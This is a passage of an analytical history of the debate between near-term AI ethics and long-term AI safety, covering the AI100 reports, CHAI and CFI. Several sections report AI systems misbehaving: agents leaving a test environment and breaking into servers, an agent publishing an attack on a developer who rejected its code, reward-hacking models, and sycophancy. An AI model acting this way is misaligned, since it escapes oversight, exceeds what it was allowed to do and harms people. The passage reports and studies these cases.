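Another argument is that present harms might contribute to an eventual catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how AI already in use could worsen other threats to humanity, even if no machine escapes control. For example, a country may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly if programs that spread false information leave it unable to agree on basic facts. This gives people worried about extinction a reason to care about misinformation, but the strength of that reason depends on the size of the effect, which nobody had estimated.

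### Four distinctions inside two labels

Carina Prunkl of FHI and Jess Whittlestone of CFI thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused some of the trouble. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they found that researchers used the labels for four different things. An issue could be "long-term" because it involved very advanced AI, because its effects would come late, because little was known about it, or because it might be extremely serious. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

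Each distinction is a matter of degree. The table gives a question for each, based on issues that Prunkl and Whittlestone discuss.

| Dimension | What varies | A research question | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced the AI is | How would AI far beyond today's change the balance of power between countries? | Much more advanced AI |
| Impacts | How far ahead the effects lie | Could unfair algorithms already in use make inequality permanent? | Distant effects |
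| Certainty | How well people understand the issue | Does a particular piece of sentencing software treat racial groups differently? | Well understood |
| Extremity | How large the effects might be | Could AI cause human extinction? | The most extreme |

The question about inequality shows why two labels are not enough. The AI exists today, but its effects might last for generations, and nobody knows how likely or severe they are. Near-term researchers may leave the question out because the effects are distant, and long-term researchers because the AI is not advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who both mostly worked on such questions, thought researchers had neglected them.

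They also used the first two dimensions to compare institutions. AI Now studied the immediate effects of current systems. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI studied mostly distant effects, of both current and advanced systems. CFI's work covered much more of the range, as its founders had intended.

The scheme does not specify how long an impact must last to count as "long-lasting". A sociologist would consider fifty years of damaged privacy a long time, but someone comparing it with extinction may consider it short. They could agree that a question concerns long-term impacts and still disagree completely about its importance.

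The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends focusing research on the period 5 to 15 years ahead. Near-term research tends to react to scandals, such as racial bias in parole software, while research on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide decisions today. This illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot predict a technology's effects until it is hard to change. Focusing on the middle period might avoid both problems, because researchers can base forecasts on current trends while there is still time to act. The approach works best if AI develops gradually. AI100's first panel looked about as far ahead and did not foresee general-purpose models.

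### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021) argued that the two communities disagreed about less than they supposed and could work together despite their remaining disagreements. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons and leave those reasons unsettled. For example, two campaigners could support a law requiring outside experts to test AI systems before release, one because the tests would reveal bias and the other because they would reveal dangerous abilities.

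Stix and Maas wanted cooperation to begin soon. They argued, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), that governments had not yet decided how to think about AI or which laws to use, and would be harder to influence once they had.

*Bridging the Gap* called the kind of agreement it proposed a "stopgap", best suited to cases where action is urgent and agreement on principles is a long way off. Somebody who thinks AI policy can wait has no reason to accept it. The paper also acknowledged that such an agreement can produce statements that commit nobody to anything, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". PAI's tenets had come close to this. Baum's example of a policy that would remain relevant as technology changed, "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", has the same fault.

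The method works for the law on testing because the law would require the same action whatever someone's reason for supporting it. It can't show how to divide a fixed budget between research on bias and research on loss of control, since the right split depends on how much weight each reason deserves.

### The case that the dispute is real

Prunkl and Whittlestone accepted that clearer language would not remove every disagreement. Some people think we owe more to those alive today than to future generations. Some think we should help the worst off first, and they are likely to work on AI and social justice regardless of how well anyone understands the risks of advanced AI. Other disagreements, unlike these moral ones, are about facts that evidence may eventually settle, such as how fast AI will improve and whether early work on a distant problem can be useful.

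By then people increasingly called the two sides "AI safety" and "AI ethics", though the names do not quite match long-term and near-term concerns. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered the simple view that AI safety covers any research meant to prevent harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms. They found it appealing but argued that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations describe their field.

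A sociological study gives one explanation for the separation. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They traced its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They found the community at work in four places:

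- Online forums and career advice, which recruit people and tell them which jobs matter.
- Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- Technical research on safety.
- Competitions that offer prizes for work on the community's questions.

These activities reinforce one another. A student may read *Superintelligence* in a university club, choose a career on the advice of people who share its concerns, and then join an AI company while still reading research on the same forums. Money also helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, supported many of the community's projects until his exchange went bankrupt that year. Ahmed and colleagues thought the community's moral convictions and claims to knowledge had become so closely connected that nobody could properly assess the claims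 without understanding the culture.

If this criticism is right, a shared research agenda leaves out much of what separates the sides. Two researchers may both study how a neural network reaches its decisions, but depend on different funders and answer to different people. The paper that made the criticism appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors extended it to computer science as a whole. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors wrote that the power and wealth of a few industrialists limited what could be said in the field's mainstream publications.

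*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy people in the global North for treating extinction as the most important risk while ignoring suffering elsewhere. Its example is the misinformation that spread in Kenya before large language models existed. It also argues that near-term researchers' focus on immediate harms does not adequately describe the global South's situation.

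These criticisms explain why people mistrust each other, but they don't show whose beliefs about AI are correct, since a community that recruits through clubs and prizes can still be right about a danger. Ahmed and colleagues also studied only the safety side. AI ethics has its own funders, conferences and career paths, which nobody had studied to the same extent. When someone posted the paper's introduction on a forum that the safety community uses, the few replies were about its long paragraphs and unclear main point. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* took the issue more seriously, and suggested that safety researchers may have given up some of academia's strengths by building their own institutions.

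In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. Huw Price, CFI's first director, and Matthew Connelly, who then led CSER, responded to this charge of distraction in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023). They replied that people can worry about two things at once, and that CFI had tried to do so since it opened. They argued mainly that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, test many healthy people with chest pain because sending one heart patient home could be fatal.

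They suggested the safety record of commercial aviation as a rough limit for AI. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or around one accident per 10 million flights. They claimed only that *Nature*'s editors could not have shown that AI was safer than this, not that it was more dangerous.

Like the 2015 agenda's comparison with home insurance, this is a good reason to spend some money on preventing extinction, but it doesn't establish how much. Even if people can worry about both near-term and long-term risks, a foundation still has to divide its budget between them.

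### Whether one concern crowds out the other

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, including Prunkl, set out the steps that the distraction argument depends on and questioned each one. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype draws attention away from present harms. They pointed out that the success of ChatGPT could more simply explain both the investment and the fear. Even if talk of extinction did increase investment, people might not give present harms less attention. They took another version more seriously, in which technology executives resist binding rules while offering to regulate themselves. This could distract governments, though it isn't clear that the executives' influence comes from talk of extinction.

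Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts ordinary readers from its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

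Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated the likelihood and impact of those outcomes.

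The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. If these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative. The adjusted P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
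|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
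| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results for immediate harms is negative, the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that third experiment, participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

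This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But participants rated each outcome separately, so they could give high ratings to everything, whereas the distraction argument concerns limited resources, such as front-page space or a foundation's budget. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read five headlines, so they could not show the effect of years of coverage. Hoes worded the finding carefully in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

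*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Crawford and Calo's 2016 complaint was mostly about researchers, and nobody had tested it with experiments like these.

### Measuring the gap between the two fields

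In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the separation in published research by looking at who writes papers with whom. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45 percent matched only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent both.

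They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They reported that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher. In networks with the same structure but randomly shuffled field labels, the figure was 21.5 percent.

The 83.1 percent figure is hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller described it as collaboration among people who work exclusively in one field, but 51 percent of the authors in this network had worked in both. They also classified authors by their papers, so someone who had written only safety papers could never have co-written one with someone who had written only ethics papers, and the separation between exclusive specialists would be 100 percent. The published figures make more sense if Roytburg and Miller assigned each author who had worked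 in both fields to one side, though they do not say they did.

The study's method also makes co-authors look more alike than they are, because a safety paper written by two people counts towards the safety label of both. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it breaks the connection between authors and their papers. The study is therefore better evidence that the two fields form separate clusters than of how separate they are.

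Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The abstract attributes this role to 5 percent of papers, but the figures are for authors. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so most of this dependence comes from a few people writing with a great many others rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

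The subjects of ethics and safety papers have more in common. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers published up to July 2025. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. The safety papers came from an earlier review and from the websites of laboratories and researchers, including CHAI and FHI. One author then sorted every paper by the risks it addressed and the remedies it proposed.

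Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both studied how to explain AI decisions, design fair tests of AI, govern it and prevent its misuse. Both also tried to learn what people value, which was the aim of CHAI's assistance games. But their purposes often differed. Ethics researchers wanted explanations so that people could hold someone responsible after a system failed, while safety researchers wanted to use explanations to prevent failures. Ethics research often involved the affected public, but safety research hardly ever did. Ethics papers did not cover how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

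Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Over the years the two sets of papers became more similar, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. This may be because safety researchers were taking up near-term concerns, but recent papers may also sound more alike because more researchers use AI to help them write.

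These results support Baum's view that the fields share technical problems. They do not test the critics' claim that the fields differ over values and money, since abstracts rarely mention either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favoured cooperation on shared problems but accepted that open confrontation may be more useful when a compromise would weaken the rules for AI. They left funding and lobbying out of their study, although they thought these might be the main causes of the most hostile disputes.

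## What the 2021 and 2026 One Hundred Year Study reports say about loss of control

AI100 provides some evidence of how worried the field is. Studies of conference papers can't measure this, though they can measure who works with whom. AI100 recruits a new panel of experts about every five years and has asked each panel the same questions since 2021, so readers can compare what successive panels wrote about loss of control.

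### The standing questions

The first panel wrote in 2016 about life in a typical North American city, and dealt with loss of control in a few reassuring sentences. AI100's standing committee, which Peter Stone now chaired, wanted the second report to draw on more disciplines and cover more of the world. It received more than 100 proposals for preparatory workshops and funded two, which took place in 2019. One was about software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other was about using AI to care for people.

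The committee also wanted to set a pattern for later reports. Horvitz had pointed out that it takes at least two points to define a line, so the committee wrote twelve "standing questions" for this panel and its successors, according to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). Stone told GeekWire that he expected future panels to reconsider the answers every five years.

Most of the questions are about subjects such as recent advances, public opinion, regulation and inequality. Two bear on loss of control: "What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?" and "What are the most pressing dangers of AI?" None is directly about it, although Horvitz had given it its own entry in his framing memo. The word "pressing" also favours near-term concerns, so a panel could consider loss of control the worst possible outcome and still leave it out because it was not urgent.

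### The dangers named in 2021

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the second panel. Its 17 members included AI researchers and specialists in law, sociology, economics and political science. They began work in autumn 2020, when the pandemic prevented them from meeting in person, and published their report in September 2021. The panel included Terah Lyons, PAI's first executive director, but not Rodney Brooks or Oren Etzioni, the best-known sceptics on the first panel.

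Near the start of AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), the panel wrote that as AI systems become more capable and society relies on them more, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". The panel evidently had Russell's problem in mind, since it cited *The Alignment Problem*, a 2020 book by Brian Christian, and then mentioned research into making AI less dependent on explicit objectives, which are easy to get wrong. Its source for that research was a progress report from CHAI. Without this context, the quoted passage could refer to judges or doctors who follow a program's advice without question.

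The 2021 report gave loss of control two sentences. In a third, the panel warned of machines that can spy and kill on a large scale. It spent the rest of a long answer on "subtler dangers at present".

The first danger was techno-solutionism, the belief that AI can solve any social problem. For example, a system that speeds up applications for social services may shut out migrants whose circumstances it does not recognise. The panel also worried that courts and employers would treat statistical predictions as facts. An audit of one program that screened job applicants found that it gave most weight to whether a person was named Jared and had played lacrosse at high school. Disinformation was another danger, because fake videos and automated accounts could leave people unable to agree on what was real.

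The panel's most instructive case was Optum's software, which helped decide which patients should receive extra care. Its designers kept race out of the data but used the future cost of treatment to measure how ill a patient was. Among people with the same medical needs, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,800 less per year, so the software rated them as healthier than they were.

The Optum case is a near-term harm with the same cause as the long-term one. The designers gave the software a goal that was easy to measure but differed from what they wanted, as in the 2015 agenda's example of the robot vacuum cleaner. The panel discussed badly specified objectives in its sentences about control and Optum under discrimination, and did not connect them, although the Optum case would have shown readers why researchers at CHAI were worried.

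The summary at the front of the report leaves loss of control out of its account of the answer on dangers, so anyone who read only the summary would not have learned that the panel had mentioned it. In its announcement, Brown University (2021) gave algorithmic discrimination and deliberate deception as its examples of risk.

The panel gave value alignment more prominence in its "grand challenges", the problems it found most inspiring. One was to build machines that cooperate smoothly with people and make decisions "aligned with fluid and complex human values and preferences". The panel warned that researchers who concentrate on scoring well in particular tests may move further from this goal. It presented alignment mainly as a goal worth achieving and said little about what might happen if researchers failed.

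### What the 2021 panel expected of AI

How urgent loss of control seems depends partly on how soon AI will become more general. In AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, the panel wrote that researchers were "still far from producing fully general AI systems". It gave the example of AlphaGo, which could only play Go even though the method used to create it was general.

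The panel did see progress, and it picked out the technology that mattered most, self-supervised learning, in which a system trains on incomplete examples, such as a sentence with its last word missing. The system learns that "I really enjoyed reading your" is more likely to end in "book" than in "bicycle". The original text contains the answers, so nobody has to label the examples and developers can use enormous amounts of text. The panel noted that this works especially well with the transformer, a type of neural network that can relate words far apart in a passage. It called transformers a promising route to more general AI because they could handle text, images and protein structures, and needed little or no retraining for a new task.

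But the panel thought AI lacked an important ingredient, common sense, which it described as a mixture of unspoken knowledge about the world, an understanding of causes and an ability to see analogies. It thought AI was very far behind people in all of these and might never catch up without a closer connection to the physical world. Brooks had made a similar argument in 2014.

The panel's largest mistake was about how far the existing methods could go. Its members considered an argument between Brooks and Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on learning by trial and error. Sutton held that over 70 years, general methods that exploit more computing power had always beaten methods that rely on human expertise. Brooks replied that each success had also needed a great deal of human ingenuity. The panel thought the answer probably lay in between. In AI100's *SQ12. Does it appear “building in how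 we think” works* (2021), it listed the limits that general methods were reaching:

- Computer chips were no longer improving at their old rate.
- The largest language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion adjustable parameters, over ten times as many as the previous record holder, and the panel thought such growth could not continue.
- Training large models used a lot of energy.
- Many problems, such as predicting the success of heart-lung transplants, offered only a few hundred examples to learn from.
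- Changing one pixel could make a system mistake a bus for a banana.
- AI systems processed language statistically and did not understand it as people do.

The panel concluded that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end", and that researchers were returning to specialised components designed by hand.

The panel was probably right that growth would slow. It cited an OpenAI estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Five years at that rate would mean 17 doublings, an increase of more than 100,000 times. The cost of developing a leading model rose only about 100 times, from about $5 million in 2021 to nearly $500 million in 2026, according to figures from the third report in Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Unless computation also became over a thousand times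 cheaper, growth must have slowed. But the panel was wrong to assume that slower growth would force researchers to change course, because it was still fast enough to produce systems that write software and do mathematics.

The AI100 committee presented the panel's closeness to the field as a strength, writing in its preface that the authors gave an "insider's" perspective, which distinguished AI100 from most other studies. The authors knew the important facts. They recognised the promise of transformers, discussed Sutton's argument and thought that interactive chat had great potential, but they lacked a reliable way to judge how much further the same methods would go. Their long experience of AI may have misled them, since the field had several times abandoned general methods for specialised ones and then returned to general ones.

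### Between the reports

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 14 months after the second report, and the third panel did not publish until four years later. This tested the argument that the first panel could safely ignore general-purpose AI because a later panel would take it up in time, and the five-year cycle proved too slow. For most of the time governments were first debating general-purpose models, AI100's latest panel report described a world without them.

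AI100 also produced a faster-moving offshoot, the AI Index, which collects data about the field every year. It is now an independent initiative at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which also hosts AI100. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has nine chapters covering research, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summed up that year's findings by saying that AI's abilities were improving quickly, and faster than people's ability to measure and manage them. The Index's data can correct a panel that underestimates the pace of progress, but people still have to judge what the data imply about risk.

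Horvitz and colleagues also returned to the subject between panels in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), an essay that cites his framing memo and the first two reports. It sets out ten priorities for AI research, policy and practice, ordered by time horizon, and includes both sides of the 2015 debate in one list. Horvitz's memo had similarly put privacy and superintelligence in the same programme of study.

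However, sorting risks by when they might arise does not rank them by importance. Ng and Russell could both have put loss of control under "later" and still disagreed about how much effort to spend on it now.

### The 2026 report

The third report, the 127-page *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the panel, which answered the twelve standing questions and added two closer studies.

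Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reprinted the panel's twelve main findings. In the tenth, which is the closest to a verdict on the 2015 debate, the panel wrote that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention.

The panel based this finding on recent events. In April 2026, Anthropic held back the public release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In July, some of OpenAI's models left a closed test environment and broke into another company's servers without anyone telling them to. The panel also reported that AI systems had made lethal targeting decisions in active conflicts without a person intervening, and it called for new rules of combat.

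These three events are evidence of different things. Claude Mythos Preview showed what a model can do, and the main fear was that people would misuse it. With the weapons, armed forces had chosen to leave people out of the decision. Only the July incident involved systems pursuing a goal their developers had not intended, which is the first part of loss of control. None of the events demonstrates the second part, that people can no longer correct or stop the system, so "emerging" is a fair word for the risk. Infobae put the finding more strongly, telling readers that these risks were already happening.

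Loss of control is still a small part of the panel's main findings. Apart from the tenth, only the sixth comes close to the subject, with a warning that powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm through cyberattacks. The other ten cover topics such as investment, science, the few American and Chinese organisations that build the most advanced AI, and the lack of international agreement on how to govern AI.

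Several near-term concerns from 2021 had become easier to measure. The panel wrote that people could no longer assume photographs and recordings were trustworthy. Nonconsensual fake intimate images had increased by 1,600 percent between 2023 and 2025. Losses to internet crime in the United States rose 26 percent in 2025, to almost $21 billion, and the panel attributed much of the rise to AI.

The evidence on jobs was mixed. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab studied workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI already does part of the work, such as programming and customer service. By June 2026, their employment was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less affected jobs. But a study by Anthropic found slower hiring of young people and no increase in unemployment, and research in Denmark found no effect on earnings or hours.

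The panel also cited two experiments on how AI changes the behaviour of its users. In one, people who talked to a chatbot designed to agree with them became less willing to settle conflicts and more certain they were right, and they preferred its answers. In the other, people could give an AI system a task with only a general goal, such as making more money, and the proportion who behaved honestly fell from 95 percent to as little as 12 percent. The second result is relevant to both sides of the old debate, because a vague goal lets a person benefit from misconduct without asking for it and also leaves the machine to choose the means, which was Russell's concern.

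The panel was also worried about the public's control over AI. It found that the public had had little say in how companies developed AI, and argued that the technology's direction should be a collective choice. People could lose this kind of control to a few companies even if every machine did what its owner wanted. In a Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

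### Comparing the three answers

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A typical North American city up to 2030 | Twelve standing questions and two workshop questions | Twelve standing questions and two closer studies |
| State of AI | Only specialised systems | Far from general, but transformers are promising | Already changing mathematics, software and the creative industries |
| Loss of control | No imminent threat, and superhuman robots probably impossible | "More concerning" as systems become more capable | Risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are emerging |
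| Other leading dangers | Bias, surveillance and exaggerated fear of AI | Techno-solutionism, bias and disinformation | Cyberattacks, fake media, concentrated power and lack of public influence |
| Military AI | Outside the scope | A case study in the answer on regulation | A transformative force in active conflicts |

Each panel took loss of control more seriously than the one before. None stopped worrying about near-term harms as a result, and the 2026 panel asked for more attention to both. This is consistent with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, although a panel writing a report of more than a hundred pages is under less pressure to choose between the two than a foundation dividing up a budget.

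The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The 2016 panel did not answer the standing questions, so only the 2021 and 2026 reports addressed the same question about dangers, and two reports are too few to establish a trend. The 2016 panel might have written more about loss of control if someone had asked it to name AI's worst dangers worldwide.

The authors also changed, and a different group might have judged the same evidence differently. The committee had more continuity. Stone chaired the first panel and then the committee that set the second panel's questions, and Sheila McIlraith, a member of that committee, later became its chair. To separate changes in opinion from changes in membership, AI100 could ask former panellists to answer the standing questions again. The 2021 panel added notes to the 2016 report on what had changed, but those are comments by new people on an old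 text.

The reports also don't record how many members held each view. Littman's panel thanked Stone for finding clever ways to settle its frequent disagreements, so a sentence about losing control may be one that everyone could accept rather than what most of them thought. Different parts of a report may even conflict. Infobae noticed that in one chapter the 2026 panel could not find AI's effect in the economic figures, but in another it treated American productivity in 2025 as an early sign of that effect.

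Wooldridge's panel admitted that its predecessor, Littman's panel, had not foreseen ChatGPT, and warned that its own report would be out of date by the time people read it. In a talk that month, Wooldridge discussed why insiders had underestimated the transformer, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026). Yet his panel wrote that the method of adding more data and computing power was reaching its limits, because good training material was scarce and costs were becoming prohibitive. This was rather like the failed forecast of Littman's panel, which had also named data and computing power as limits.

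The 2021 panel expected researchers to go back to components designed by hand, while the 2026 panel expected progress from more efficient algorithms and from systems that spend more computation on reasoning before they answer, which developers were already building. The 2026 panel also wrote that if the current pace continued, the next five years would be as surprising as the last five.

A panel that underestimates progress will probably also be late to recognise the risks of more capable machines. The 2015 research agenda contained all the main arguments about loss of control, but the 2016 panel did not examine them and the 2021 panel only touched on them. The subject first appeared in AI100's main findings after models had begun to behave in ways their developers did not intend. Waiting for incidents protects a study from raising false alarms, and it works well for harms such as biased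 software, which people can correct once they notice them. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had wanted research on control to begin earlier because they feared that people might not be able to correct a failure in a sufficiently capable machine.

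## CHAI, CFI and the Partnership on AI since ChatGPT, 2022–2026

AI100's panels disbanded after each report, but CHAI, CFI and PAI had permanent staff who could respond as soon as ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to the public in November 2022. Some were better placed to respond than others. CHAI had spent six years on a theory of machines that learn what people want, but the new systems worked differently. CFI had three or four years left of its ten-year grant. PAI was supposed to help its members handle AI carefully, but the largest of them were now competing to release it.

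### CHAI and Russell's campaign

Developers train a chatbot's neural network to predict text and then adjust it with rewards, rather than building the chatbot as an assistance game. Some rewards come from people who rate its answers, and others from programs that check, for example, whether code passes its tests. Unlike a machine in an assistance game, a system trained to pass a test has no incentive to check whether the test measures what people want. Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* summarises Russell's view of this history, which ends with models that relentlessly pursue such rewards by whatever means necessary. He had warned against fixed objectives of this kind in *Human Compatible*.

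CHAI's recent research is mostly about the kinds of systems developers actually build. Longterm Wiki's *CHAI News & Research Updates*, a summary of the centre's news page, lists topics including political neutrality, sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of telling people what they want to hear) and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. For example, a program that always finds a coin at the right-hand end of a game level may learn to run right instead of learning to collect coins, and nobody notices until the coin is moved. This problem is closer to Carey's objection, that people most need an off switch when the machine's model is wrong, than to the theorem he was criticising.

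CHAI still studies when a machine should act by itself and when it should hand over to an expert, in a project called "Learning to Yield and Request Control". The robot in the Off-Switch Game could calculate whether waiting was worthwhile, but a trained network has to learn to recognise situations it can't handle, so CHAI now relies less on the original mathematics.

The centre has also influenced AI companies through people who left it or took other posts. Rohin Shah, who started the Alignment Newsletter, joined DeepMind to work on safety. In 2024 Anca Dragan, one of the founding faculty, took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on the papers about assistance games and the off switch, became a professor at MIT. Open Philanthropy had funded CHAI in the hope of creating careers like these. Its renewal grant ran from January 2021 to January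 2026.

By then Russell was giving much of his attention to politics. He is president pro tempore of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), founded in 2024, which Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, helps run. Its name combines "safety" and "ethics", the terms the two sides of the old debate use for themselves. The association has 136 affiliated organisations, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unofficial summary of its first public question-and-answer session. In the session, Russell argued that capital, not evidence, was driving the effort to keep AI unregulated.

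In February 2026 Russell took this argument to two international meetings. At a summit in India, he accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette with humanity (Bove, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, 2026). Three earlier summits in the series had produced only voluntary promises from companies. Russell said he had come because it helps if each government understands the issue (The Jakarta Post, *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, 2026). A week later, at a conference that IASEAI held with UNESCO in Paris, he described "flashing warning signals" in AI systems' behaviour and test results, including agents that escaped human control or plotted to (The Star, *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*, 2026).

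Russell's examples vary in strength. In NDTV's *We are losing control*, he described an AI agent that had submitted code to a software library. When a developer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of bias and ego, and later took it down. Russell also mentioned emails he receives from AI systems that claim to be conscious and demand rights. The emails prove little, since a language model can produce them by imitating stories about conscious machines. The blog post is better evidence, because the agent found a harmful way to pursue a dull task, but people could still switch the agent off. The escape of OpenAI's agents that July was a stronger case than anything Russell had cited in February.

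He proposes that developers should have to show, before releasing a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a fixed threshold. According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, people accept a one-in-a-million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, and might accept a one-in-100-million chance that AI causes human extinction. Some chief executives put the extinction risk nearer one in ten, which is ten million times the level people might accept.

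Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown partly because they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records of very capable AI escaping control, so no developer could now demonstrate a risk of one in 100 million, and the executives' estimate of one in ten is also a guess. Under Russell's rule, a developer who could not calculate the risk could not release the system. People who think the danger is negligible will object that this rule would keep useful machines from patients and pupils, as Horvitz worried in 2014. The two sides disagree about who should bear the burden of this uncertainty. Russell places it on the company that wants to sell the system, which is reasonable if the possible harm is irreversible.

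The proposal also does not depend on assistance games. A developer could meet the threshold by any method that worked, so a government that thought CHAI's theory mistaken could still adopt the proposal. CHAI has been at the loss-of-control end of the debate since it was founded, though it now does more work on present-day chatbots and its founder spends more time trying to persuade governments.

### CFI after the Leverhulme grant

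CFI has changed more. Rachel Adams had become its executive director by July 2026. Stephen Cave, who ran the centre day to day in its early years, is now its academic director and also co-directs the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, according to the institute's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

Adams came from the near-term side of the debate. She founded the Global Center on AI Governance, which works on fair and inclusive uses of AI, and wrote *The New Empire of AI*, about global inequality. She also co-led the drafting of the African Union's continental AI strategy, and her research covers decolonisation, gender and human rights, according to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*. CFI had been moving towards these subjects since it planned its Decolonising AI project.

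Cambridge still studies loss of control after her appointment. The institute's three centres are CFI, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, and CSER, which studies threats to humanity's future. CFI's founders had wanted a centre separate from CSER so that it could study more than catastrophe. Now that both belong to one institute, CFI can concentrate on justice while CSER studies extinction. This is convenient, but it could weaken the original idea of having the same people think about both. The main safeguards against that are CFI's AI: Futures and Responsibility programme and its programme on kinds of intelligence.

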